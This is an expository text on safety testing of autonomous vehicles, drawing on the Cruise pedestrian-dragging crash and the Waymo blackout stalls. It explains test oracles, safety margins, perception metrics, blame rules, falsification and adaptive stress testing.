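The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. The woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The timings below come from Exponent and from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which reconstructs the crash from the published reports. Time zero is when the robotaxi hit her.

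| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The robotaxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi is about 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer. |
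| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her. |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop, about 20 feet further on. |

The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. Its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the planning software compared them only with the robotaxi's own route, not with each other. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi finally braked because something it could not identify was in the road ahead.

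After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who or what was involved, where the impact had occurred on the car and how severe it seemed. To locate the impact, the software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was so close to the car that the lidar sensors involved could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, for which its rule was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly, so it drove on.

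According to Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the car reached 7.7 mph while dragging the woman. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one of its wheels had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the system into a degraded state. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

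The software was wrong to record a side impact, but pulling over was what Cruise's design prescribed after one, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Pulling over also had a sensible aim, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another collision. The industry calls such a stable stop a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman stresses that the risk need not be minimal. However, the design did not require the car to establish where the person was before it moved. This omission would have mattered even if the software had located every impact correctly, because someone can also end up under a car after a side impact.

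The crash doesn't show the effect of the gap alone, because the car also misread the impact. A correct reading would have led to an emergency stop and prevented the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that, with its update, the car would have stayed still. The update changed the subsystem that both detects collisions and selects the response, so it could have improved the detection, changed the rule, or both.

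Knowing the position of every person near the car, including underneath it, would have exposed the danger, and Koopman recommends that a car establish this before it moves. In a simulation, testers would have to let the scenario continue after the first impact and record where the person is when the car drives off. If the simulation ended at the impact, they would see only the first collision, which Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided either. The video that Cruise showed to journalists similarly ended before the car dragged the person.

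The same car had earlier made an unsafe decision without any error in perception. It sped up while the woman was still in its lane because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that this was inconsistent with California's rules, which require drivers to take care around a pedestrian in a crosswalk and slow down or otherwise protect them. Speeding up also left the car less time to react if she turned back. The car would have passed a test that only compared its predictions with her actual path. To find the danger, testers would also have to ask whether the car could have stopped if she had turned around. Correct labels can also hide danger when a car identifies every object but misreads the situation.

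### Cautious cars that block a city

Koopman recommended that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision before it moves. He thought Cruise might have chosen the quick pullover because the public had criticised robotaxis for getting stranded and blocking traffic. Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets in the same city while they waited for human help.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes these requests as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. The company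 says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

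About 70 remote workers are available at any one time for Waymo's whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. A team like this can fall behind suddenly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and the last will wait another seven and a half minutes, even though every car has followed the same rule throughout. The waiting cars also hold up the traffic behind them, including other robotaxis, as Smith observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*.

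It is less clear how much the cars hindered emergency services. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) quotes city supervisor Bilal Mahmood as saying that stalled Waymos had disrupted emergency vehicles on their way to the substation. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo's representative admitted that its cars had obstructed emergency responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company's later filing mentions two cars that responders had to move themselves.

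Waymo called the situation a novel challenge, but Koopman considered the failure entirely foreseeable, Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that it was not an edge case because California loses power all the time. The critics have the better argument, because Waymo already knew about dark traffic lights and had handled smaller outages but missed the effect of scale.

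People also disagree about the cause. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with their base, while Waymo, in its filing, blames the backlog of requests. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one.

The blackout can be interpreted as an example of a false correct decision, because asking for confirmation at an uncertain intersection looks correct in a test of a single car and is usually safe if the answer comes quickly. It became dangerous when many cars asked at once and the answers came late. Waymo and these critics do not describe the blackout this way, and it could also be called a failure of staffing or emergency planning.

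Someone has to observe the whole fleet to see this danger, including how many cars are waiting, how long they have waited and whom they are blocking. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. On the day of the blackout, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service, so an alert might have shortened the disruption considerably.

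Testers could have looked for the problem beforehand by simulating hundreds of cars that share one team of remote workers and measuring how long a fire engine takes to get through. Smith suspects that part of the difficulty comes from treating each vehicle as independent instead of as part of a larger system. Koopman wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials, which would also test whether the company and the city can reach each other. City officials had trouble contacting Waymo during the blackout, and the company took responsibility for this at a city hearing in March 2026.

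The software change addresses power cuts, but other events can also leave a fleet's cars stuck. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, several autonomous vehicles stalled in traffic lanes during the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, and some took three to four hours to remove. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to require companies to show through testing that their cars can handle large public events.

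### Are these all specification errors?

One could object that a false correct decision is just a specification error under a new name, and for these two cases the objection is largely right. If Cruise had required its cars to locate an injured person before moving, and Waymo had limited how long its cars could block an intersection, ordinary tests of those requirements could have revealed both problems. The objection is also useful because it directs engineers to the rules they need to change. They would find little by looking only for broken parts.

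The objection does not apply to the median program, because its specification, to return the middle value, is complete. The fault is in the code, and a test with the numbers 3, 3 and 5 can't reveal it. Similarly, "do not hit pedestrians" is a good requirement for a car that has so far avoided them by luck.

Testers usually derive the oracle from the specification, so a requirement missing from the specification is usually missing from the oracle too. Calling the omission a specification error therefore does not help them find it. A more careful review helps only if the reviewers can imagine the missing hazard and take it seriously. Koopman reports that even after the crash, Cruise staff used the words "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have kept track of the woman. He concludes that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical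 safety engineering.

A requirement as broad as "cause no unreasonable harm" would cover every case, but testers cannot apply it until they decide which harms to look for, over what area and for how long. They could adopt it for the Cruise car and still miss the dragging if their simulation stopped at the first impact.

A specification can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. Waymo's rule about asking for confirmation may have been reasonable for a small fleet, but it became a hazard as the fleet grew. Good requirements can also conflict. A rule to wait for a human after any unusual event would have protected the woman in San Francisco, but it would have made the problems during the blackout worse. A rule to clear the lane quickly would have had the opposite effects. Engineers therefore have to specify when each rule applies, and they need tests that measure the harm on both sides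 of that boundary to check whether it is in the right place.

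## Judging test runs by safety as well as by correctness

A simulator can produce thousands of new scenarios overnight, but they don't come with correct answers, so someone still has to decide whether the car behaved acceptably in each one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues found in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that researchers had paid much less attention to judging test results automatically than to generating test inputs.

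We can judge a real test oracle by comparing it with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is truly acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything acceptable. In general, no oracle is both. An oracle that accepts a false correct decision, one that looks correct but is unsafe, is unsound.

*Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (Litton, Drusinsky and Michael, 2024) gives the example of a traffic light, which is easy to check because a yellow light must turn red next. Nobody can list the right responses of a driverless car in this way, so the paper proposes training a classifier on simulated runs to recognise incorrect behaviour. The classifier still depends on the criterion used to sort its training runs into good and bad.

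Testers often settle for checking that there was no collision, which they can do in any scenario without a specification. But this check doesn't distinguish a car that passes a cyclist with two metres to spare from one that passes with five centimetres.

### Systems without a safety specification

Testers could do better if developers told them what safe behaviour means, but developers often don't. A team at Carnegie Mellon University tested more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years, and most had no testable safety specification in their design documents, according to Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*.

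The team replayed recorded messages between the parts of a system with some of the values altered. It then checked for software crashes and for violations of invariants, which are properties that must always hold, such as a speed limit. One unmanned ground vehicle came with a concrete safety specification. The team found 27 bugs in it, 22 of them only through the invariant checks.

For other systems, the testers wrote simple invariants themselves, using the documentation and the system's normal behaviour. In the drone software ArduPilot, they found that a drone could exceed its speed limit while each component of its velocity stayed below that limit. Under a limit of 5 metres per second, for example, a drone flying north at 4 and east at 4 is moving at 5.7. The testers also reported that an assistance robot could hit itself with its arm. The developers did not fix this, and the robot later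 hit itself in use and wrecked the tool at the end of the arm.

All nine systems with published results had at least one safety failure that a crash check would have missed. The team selected these nine because it had checked invariants on them, so the results don't show how common such failures are in other systems. A tester who took invariants only from manuals and normal runs also would not have learned that a robotaxi must locate an injured person before it moves.

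### How close a run came to a collision

Time to collision is the simplest measure of a near miss between two vehicles in the same lane. If R is the gap and Δv is the speed at which it is closing, then

time to collision = R / Δv.

A taxi travelling at 15 metres per second is 30 metres behind a car travelling at 5 metres per second. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so the taxi will hit the car in 3 seconds if neither changes speed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) treats a time to collision of more than 3 seconds as safe, 1 to 2 seconds as critical and less than 1 second as imminent danger.

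Three seconds can be comfortable or alarming, depending on the speed. The constant braking that the taxi needs to avoid the collision is

a = Δv² / (2 (R − Δv · t)),

where t is the taxi's reaction time and the car in front holds its speed. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the taxi needs 100 / (2 × 27), or about 1.9 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. If it were closing at 30 metres per second from 90 metres away, the time to collision would again be 3 seconds, but it would need about 5.6. Kaul and colleagues class anything from 4 to 6 as critical.

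Time to collision also fails at junctions. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* that it is often infinite there, because a simple forecast rarely puts two crossing vehicles at the same point at the same moment. A taxi that crosses half a second behind a cyclist may therefore get a perfect score. Testers can instead measure the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it. Westhofen and colleagues advise combining several measures, since each captures only some aspects of danger.

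### Turning a rule into a margin

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about time, with operators such as "always" and "within two seconds". Signal temporal logic applies these rules to continuous quantities. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives the example of a robot's distance to the nearest obstacle. Each rule yields a pass or fail and a number, the margin by which the rule was met or broken.

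*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets out how to calculate it. For a single condition, such as "the distance is at least d", the margin is the distance minus d. Two conditions joined by "and" have the smaller of their two margins, and two joined by "or" have the larger. "Always" works like a long chain of "and", with one link for each moment, so the rule "always keep at least d metres away" has the margin

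margin = minimum over time of (distance − d).

Suppose d is 1.5 metres and a taxi passes a cyclist in three runs. Its closest distances are 4.0, 1.6 and 0.9 metres, so the margins are +2.5, +0.1 and −0.6. All three runs pass the "no collision" oracle, but the margins show that the taxi nearly broke the rule in the second run and broke it in the third. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) explains that when the margin is zero, the slightest disturbance can change the verdict. Search algorithms use the margin to guide the search towards failures.

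The same method works for rules that don't involve distance. For example, a rule could require a car to stay still once it has stopped after hitting someone. The Cruise robotaxi reached 7.7 miles per hour while dragging the woman, so its margin under this rule would have been −7.7.

When a rule combines a distance with a speed, its margin is the smaller of a value in metres and a value in metres per second, so the choice of units can decide which one counts. A margin in metres also ignores the harm at stake. Driving slowly past a parked van with 30 centimetres to spare gives a smaller margin than passing a child at 50 kilometres per hour with 50 centimetres to spare. Testers can correct for this by increasing d with speed and with the vulnerability of the other person, but they have to choose these values themselves.

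### Weighting perception errors by danger

Developers often test the perception software separately, by comparing the objects it detects in recordings with a list of those that were there. The usual score, average precision, rises when the software finds real objects and falls when it reports objects that weren't there. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that this score takes no account of an object's type or speed. Missing a pedestrian in the car's path lowers the score no more than missing one who is walking away on the far pavement.

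Kaul and colleagues found that most perception errors were harmless. They ran three perception systems on two public collections of driving recordings. For each object a system missed, they calculated the hardest braking the car would have needed, and for each phantom object, the speed the car would have lost unnecessarily. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. The method also rated many harmless errors as critical because it ignores lanes. In one collection, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the method for finding errors worth a closer look, not for certifying safety.

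Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner decide which errors matter. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds or so, given a map and the objects around it. The network produces a probability for each small square of road at each future moment. They run it once with the true objects, which gives probabilities P, and once with the objects the perception software detected, which gives Q. The score, called PKL, adds up the difference between the two over all future moments:

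PKL = Σ over moments of Σ over positions of P · ln(P / Q).

It is zero for perfect perception and grows as the errors change the predicted path.

A simplified example has one moment and two possible positions, "stopped" and "driven on". With a pedestrian ahead, the planner gives "stopped" a probability of 0.9. If the software misses the pedestrian, that probability falls to 0.1, and the score is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the software misses a distant parked car instead, the probability might fall only to 0.89, for a score of about 0.0005.

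Philion and colleagues tested PKL on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. They deleted five vehicles at a time from the detected objects. PKL became worse when the deleted vehicles were closer or faster, while nuScenes's standard score hardly changed. They then picked 75 scenes in which the two scores ranked two sets of errors in opposite orders, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. Of 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking. Some workers' comments suggested that they had not understood the task, and the study measured opinions about danger, not crashes.

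*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of 16 object detectors with the number of collisions the same simulated car had when using each one. Plain average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions, and giving nearby objects more weight raised this to 0.955. A planner-based score, the average distance between the paths planned with true and with detected objects, had a correlation of only 0.77. The study did not test PKL itself and used only one planner. With 16 detectors, chance could also explain part of the differences between these correlations.

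In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), Liao, Cheng and colleagues also use a simple geometric score, which penalises software for placing an object farther away than it is or failing to cover the side facing the car. Combined with a standard score, it had a correlation of 0.925 with simulated collisions, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision. They also trained a driving system to give more weight to the near side of objects, which cut its collision rate by nearly 30%.

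PKL also has weaknesses. According to *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), PKL's planner doesn't receive the route as input, so at an intersection it may be unable to determine whether the car will turn left or right, and hence which missed objects matter. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes phantom objects that greatly changed the planner's calculations but left the chosen path almost the same. PKL registered little error in these cases, so the metric itself is subject to coincidental correctness. On present evidence, developers should prefer weights for distance and coverage, and use planner-based scores as a secondary check.

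### Comparing runs that should agree

Metamorphic testing helps when a tester doesn't know the right answer but knows how the answers from two runs should relate. The tester changes a scenario in a way that should not affect the outcome, or should affect it in a known way, and compares the two runs. Barr and colleagues count such relations as partial oracles.

The faulty median program from the previous section returns 1 when given 2, 1, 3 but returns 2 when given 1, 2, 3. Order doesn't affect the median, so a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the median.

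*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from driving. Some autopilots passed a scenario but failed it when testers rotated all the vehicles on the map without changing their distances or speeds. The original pass must have depended on something irrelevant, such as compass direction, and inspecting that run alone would not have revealed this. In the other example, the autopilot LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added another car 10 metres behind that one, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car made the merge no harder.

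A mismatch shows that the autopilot reacts to things that should not matter, but it doesn't prove danger, since LMDrive's second decision was safe. If an autopilot chooses partly at random, testers need to repeat each run before they attribute a mismatch to the change they made. A car that fails to detect the pedestrian in both versions will pass, because the two runs agree.

### When a pass means something

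Li and colleagues examine what makes a driving test's verdict valid. They call it false acceptance when a car passes by luck, and false rejection when it fails a test that no car could have passed.

Li and colleagues illustrate false acceptance with a merge. The tested car and another car approach the merge point at the same constant speed. They collide only if both are within 5 metres of it at the same time, which requires their starting distances to differ by no more than 10 metres. Suppose the tested car starts 50 metres away and the other starts at a random point up to 100 metres away. A car that ignores all other traffic will pass 80% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that a test is relevant only if the car would fail it by keeping its initial speed. By this standard, miles driven without incident are weak evidence, and testers should count the conflicts a car met and record how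 it resolved them.

The oracle must also check that the car makes progress. In the tests, the Autoware autopilot never completed a lane change, however much room it had, and an oracle that checked only for collisions would have given it a perfect score.

Counting failures can also be misleading. One test generator produced 52 accidents, but they came from only four distinct situations, repeated with irrelevant objects in different places.

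Even a valid pass may reveal little about similar scenarios. Li and colleagues found that five of eight open autopilots could pass a hard test but fail an easier version of it. Seven of the eight could brake safely from 30 metres per second but not from a lower speed that they had passed through while slowing down. Apollo, for example, needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. Testers tend to assume that neither problem occurs. Li and colleagues want developers to design autopilots to be consistent in both respects, but they doubt that anyone can guarantee this for systems that learn to drive end to end.

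### Collisions that the car could not avoid

A simulator can easily create crashes that no driver could prevent, such as by making another car swerve into the taxi from a metre away. If testers count these as failures, developers will waste time on them. Li and colleagues collected figures from several test generators. Other vehicles were to blame for all 1,109 accidents produced by one generator, 151 of the 192 produced by another, and 10 of the 31 produced by a third.

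Testers have tried several rules for deciding which collisions to count.

| Rule | A collision counts against the car if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic law | the other road users obeyed the law | It ignores avoidable crashes with people who break the law. |
| Physical limits | a safe manoeuvre existed at the start | It ignores how the car got into that position. |
| Reference controller | another controller or a solver can avoid the crash | It excuses the car whenever the reference also fails. |
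| Identical software | it happens among cars that all run the tested autopilot | It leaves out human mistakes. |

Li and colleagues combine the first two rules. They test cars only under "nominal" conditions, in which everybody else obeys the law and there are no temporary construction sites. They then calculate whether the car had a safe option. Suppose a taxi approaches a junction at 10 metres per second and must give way. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop. If it starts 15 metres from the junction, it can always wait, and any collision is its fault. If it starts 8 metres away, it can't stop in time and has to cross first. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches the conflict point in about 0.75 seconds. A car approaching at 15 metres per second must therefore start at least 11 metres from that point, and the taxi needs about 13 clear metres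 beyond the junction to stop behind any vehicle there. If either gap is smaller, the taxi has no safe option, and testers should discard the test.

The calculation is more objective than an argument about blame, but its result depends on when the test begins. If the taxi approached the junction too fast to stop, it created the impossible situation itself. Testers can avoid excusing this by starting the scenario earlier.

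The legal condition makes sense for deciding who is at fault, but it is harder to defend as a test of safety, because people do run stop signs and a good driver often avoids hitting them. Construction sites are common enough that Waymo paused a freeway service to handle them better. Li and colleagues accept that such conditions also need testing, by other methods. A safer policy is to apply the physical rule to every scenario, lawful or not, and record legal fault separately.

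An unavoidable collision can still show how well a car responded. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of the same taxi, and the taxi needs 0.3 seconds to react, it will hit the person at about 7 metres per second even if it brakes as hard as it can. If it doesn't brake, it will hit them at 10 metres per second. Testers who discard the run miss this difference and everything that happens after the impact. Testers who applied the legal rule to the Cruise crash would have discarded it because the woman had crossed against the signal, and they would have missed the car dragging her.

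## Searching for and generating scenarios that cause failures

A safety margin measures how close a run came to disaster, so a search program can use it to choose which run to try next. Testers set limits on what can happen, and the program looks for the worst case within them, so testers no longer have to guess which scenarios are dangerous. Engineers can then replay the failing scenario, study it and fix the cause, but the search doesn't show how often such failures would happen on the road.

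### Falsification

Falsification is the search for a scenario in which a system breaks a stated safety requirement. A program chooses values for the scenario's parameters, simulates the run, and calculates the margin by which the system met the requirement. It uses that result to choose the next values, and repeats this until the margin falls below zero, which means the system failed, or until time runs out.

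Suppose another car cuts in front of a taxi and then holds its speed. The search can vary the gap between them and how fast the taxi is closing it. The taxi brakes at 5 metres per second squared after 0.3 seconds, and the margin is the smallest gap during the run.

| Run | Starting gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 3.2 |
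| 4 | 12 | 10 | −1 (crash) |

The shorter gap in the second run reduced the margin, so the program kept that gap and began to raise the speed. With an oracle that checked only for collisions, the first three runs would all have passed, and the program would have had no basis for choosing one direction over another.

For this taxi, a formula would have given the answer directly. Nobody has such a formula for a controller built from large neural networks, so most search programs treat the controller as a black box and use only the results of the runs. An overview by the Stanford AI Lab describes several families of search. Some use general optimisation methods, such as genetic algorithms, to choose everything that happens in a scenario at once. This becomes difficult in long scenarios because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly. With three options at each of 50 time steps, there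 are about 7 × 10^23.

Other programs build the scenario step by step. One method builds a tree of situations by repeatedly extending it towards those it has not yet reached. Researchers used it to find failures of an adaptive cruise control system that occurred only when the car in front moved in a complicated way, which random sampling would rarely have produced.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the system is safe, because it may have missed scenarios that cause them. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how confident testers can be in a system's safety after such a search.

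### Adaptive stress testing

An adversary with enough freedom can nearly always cause a crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. They therefore search for the most likely way for the system to fail.

Their method needs a simulator and a model of how likely each disturbance is. A disturbance can be anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of direction. At each time step, a program that plays the adversary chooses a disturbance x, the simulator moves from its current state s to the next one, and the adversary receives a reward:

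```
R_E             if the run ends in a failure
−d              if the run ends without a failure
log p(x | s)    at every earlier step
```

R_E is a fixed bonus. The miss distance d is the closest the run came to failure, so a near miss lowers the adversary's reward less than an uneventful run does. The third line penalises unlikely disturbances, where p(x | s) is the probability (or probability density, for continuous quantities) of the chosen disturbance in that state. Through reinforcement learning, the adversary learns by trial and error over many runs which choices bring the highest total reward.

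The reward uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose the adversary can cause a crash with three disturbances that each have a probability of 0.1, or with two common ones of 0.9 and a rare one of 0.0001. The total penalty is 6.9 for the first way and 9.4 for the second, so the adversary learns the first, which is about 12 times as likely. The bonus must be large enough that any failure scores higher than a run without one.

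Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when their aircraft is about to collide with another. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software only in compiled form, so the adversary had no access to the software's internal state. Instead, it chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so engineers can also replay any failure exactly.

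Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated runs for each. The search found a near mid-air collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 encounters. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

Several failures came from bad timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay, so the pilot who had been told to climb was now below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. ACAS X later reversed its instruction, but the pilots again needed time to respond, and the aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter.

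In another failure, one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply. Lee and colleagues considered this combination very unlikely in practice, yet their traffic model assigned it a probability density about 12 times that of the first encounter. The search's ranking of failures is only as accurate as its model of disturbances.

A variant of the method runs two simulators side by side and rewards the adversary when one system fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. A carmaker could also use it to find out what a software update has made worse.

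*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. In one failure, a curved segment ran about 3 nautical miles past the waypoint where it should have ended.

### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the method on a simulated car that approaches a crosswalk at up to 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled how the pedestrians moved and how much noise the car's sensors added to their positions and speeds. Its reward was

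```
0                           if the car hits a pedestrian
−10,000 − 1,000 × distance  if the run ends without a collision
−ln(1 + M)                  at every other step
```

where M measures how far the disturbance is from the expected one. For a single quantity, it is the number of standard deviations.

The researchers compared two ways of training the adversary: a tree search like the one used for ACAS X, and a neural network. Both found collisions in all three scenarios. The neural network found collisions that were more likely to occur, and it needed about 600 times fewer simulation steps in the first scenario and 1,600 times fewer in the third. In the second, which was easy, it needed a little under half as many.

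In the first and third scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian and concluded that these collisions didn't help the car's designers see what to improve. In the second, the pedestrian started farther from the road and kept walking. The car ignored everyone who was not yet on the road, so it detected the pedestrian too late. The designers could fix this by making the car monitor the kerb as well.

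The useful failure, in the second scenario, was also by far the most likely. The neural network's total penalty was 1.7 there, compared with 62 and 52 in the other two scenarios. Three scenarios are too few to establish a general rule, but a high penalty is a reasonable sign that a failure may depend on bizarre behaviour. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires one of the rules for assigning blame discussed earlier.

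Their penalty is only a rough substitute for the logarithm of the probability. One jolt of 10 standard deviations receives a penalty of ln 11, or 2.4, while four nudges of one standard deviation receive 2.8 in total. The adversary would therefore choose the jolt, although the four nudges are vastly more likely under the bell curve that the researchers assume for pedestrians' movements.

### Exceptional input values

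Robustness testing sends a system invalid or extreme inputs and checks whether it still behaves safely. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes a version that uses a dictionary of values for each type of data. The dictionary for numbers might contain ordinary values as well as zero, infinity and "not a number" (NaN), which computers use for the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0. The tester feeds random combinations of these values into the connections between the system's parts.

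NaN is dangerous because any test of whether it is smaller or larger than another number returns false. Suppose a taxi's software has the rule "if the distance is less than 10 metres, brake". If an upstream fault turns the distance into NaN, the condition is false and the taxi doesn't brake. Ordinary driving won't reveal this problem until the fault occurs.

Koopman and Wagner report failures caused by NaN and infinity, by clocks that jumped or ran backwards, by old data that the system should have rejected, and by lists of detected objects that filled the memory. They say that such tests commonly find defects that extensive field testing missed, including basic design faults such as missing redundancy. They are summarizing their experience and give no counts. The bugs that Zizyte and colleagues found by altering recorded messages are further evidence that the approach works.

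Koopman and Wagner call robustness testing a targeted form of fuzzing. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, defines fuzzing as testing with large volumes of random or nearly random inputs. Like falsification, many fuzzers use feedback to choose the next input. One of these, RVFuzzer, alters the control parameters of robotic vehicles to look for settings that the software accepts but that make the vehicles' motion unstable. Fuzzing doesn't require a description of correct behaviour, but testers still need safety rules like those of Zizyte and colleagues to notice failures other than software crashes.

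### Where new scenarios come from

A search needs a scenario to vary. Testers can get one from several sources, which differ in what keeps the results realistic.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | What keeps it realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A description of the system and its possible actions | Circumstances in which an action is dangerous | Experts' judgement |
| Crash records | Reports and videos of crashes | Variations on a typical crash | Speeds and distances measured in real crashes |
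| Operating logs | Recordings of the system in use | A simulated copy, then harder versions | Comparison of the copy with the recording |
| Diffusion model | Recorded traffic and a type of failure to aim for | Movements of other road users | A penalty for departing from ordinary traffic |
| Language model | A description or pictures of a scene | A choice of which road user should cause trouble | Rules about what is physically plausible |
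| World model | Recorded sensor data and the car's actions | The sensor data that would follow | Similarity to the recordings |

Hazard analysis is the only one of these approaches that needs no data. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a widely used method, analysts list everything the controller can do and ask when each action would be dangerous if the system left it out, performed it, performed it at the wrong time, or continued it for too long or too short a time. For example, asking when it would be dangerous to pull over after a collision leads to cases such as somebody being under the car. Analysts could have found the flaw in Cruise's design this way, without a simulator, but only if they had thought of the person under the car and taken the case seriously.

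A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will continue, given what the sensors have recorded so far and what the car does next. Unlike a list of vehicle positions, it can provide camera images for a system that drives directly from them. However, these images can look convincing and still be physically wrong, for example if a van disappears behind a lorry and never comes out.

### Searching around real crashes

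*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) started with 143 crashes between passenger cars from a Chinese database, most of them presumably familiar kinds of accident. The study focused on rear-end crashes, the most common type, and reconstructed speeds and positions from video.

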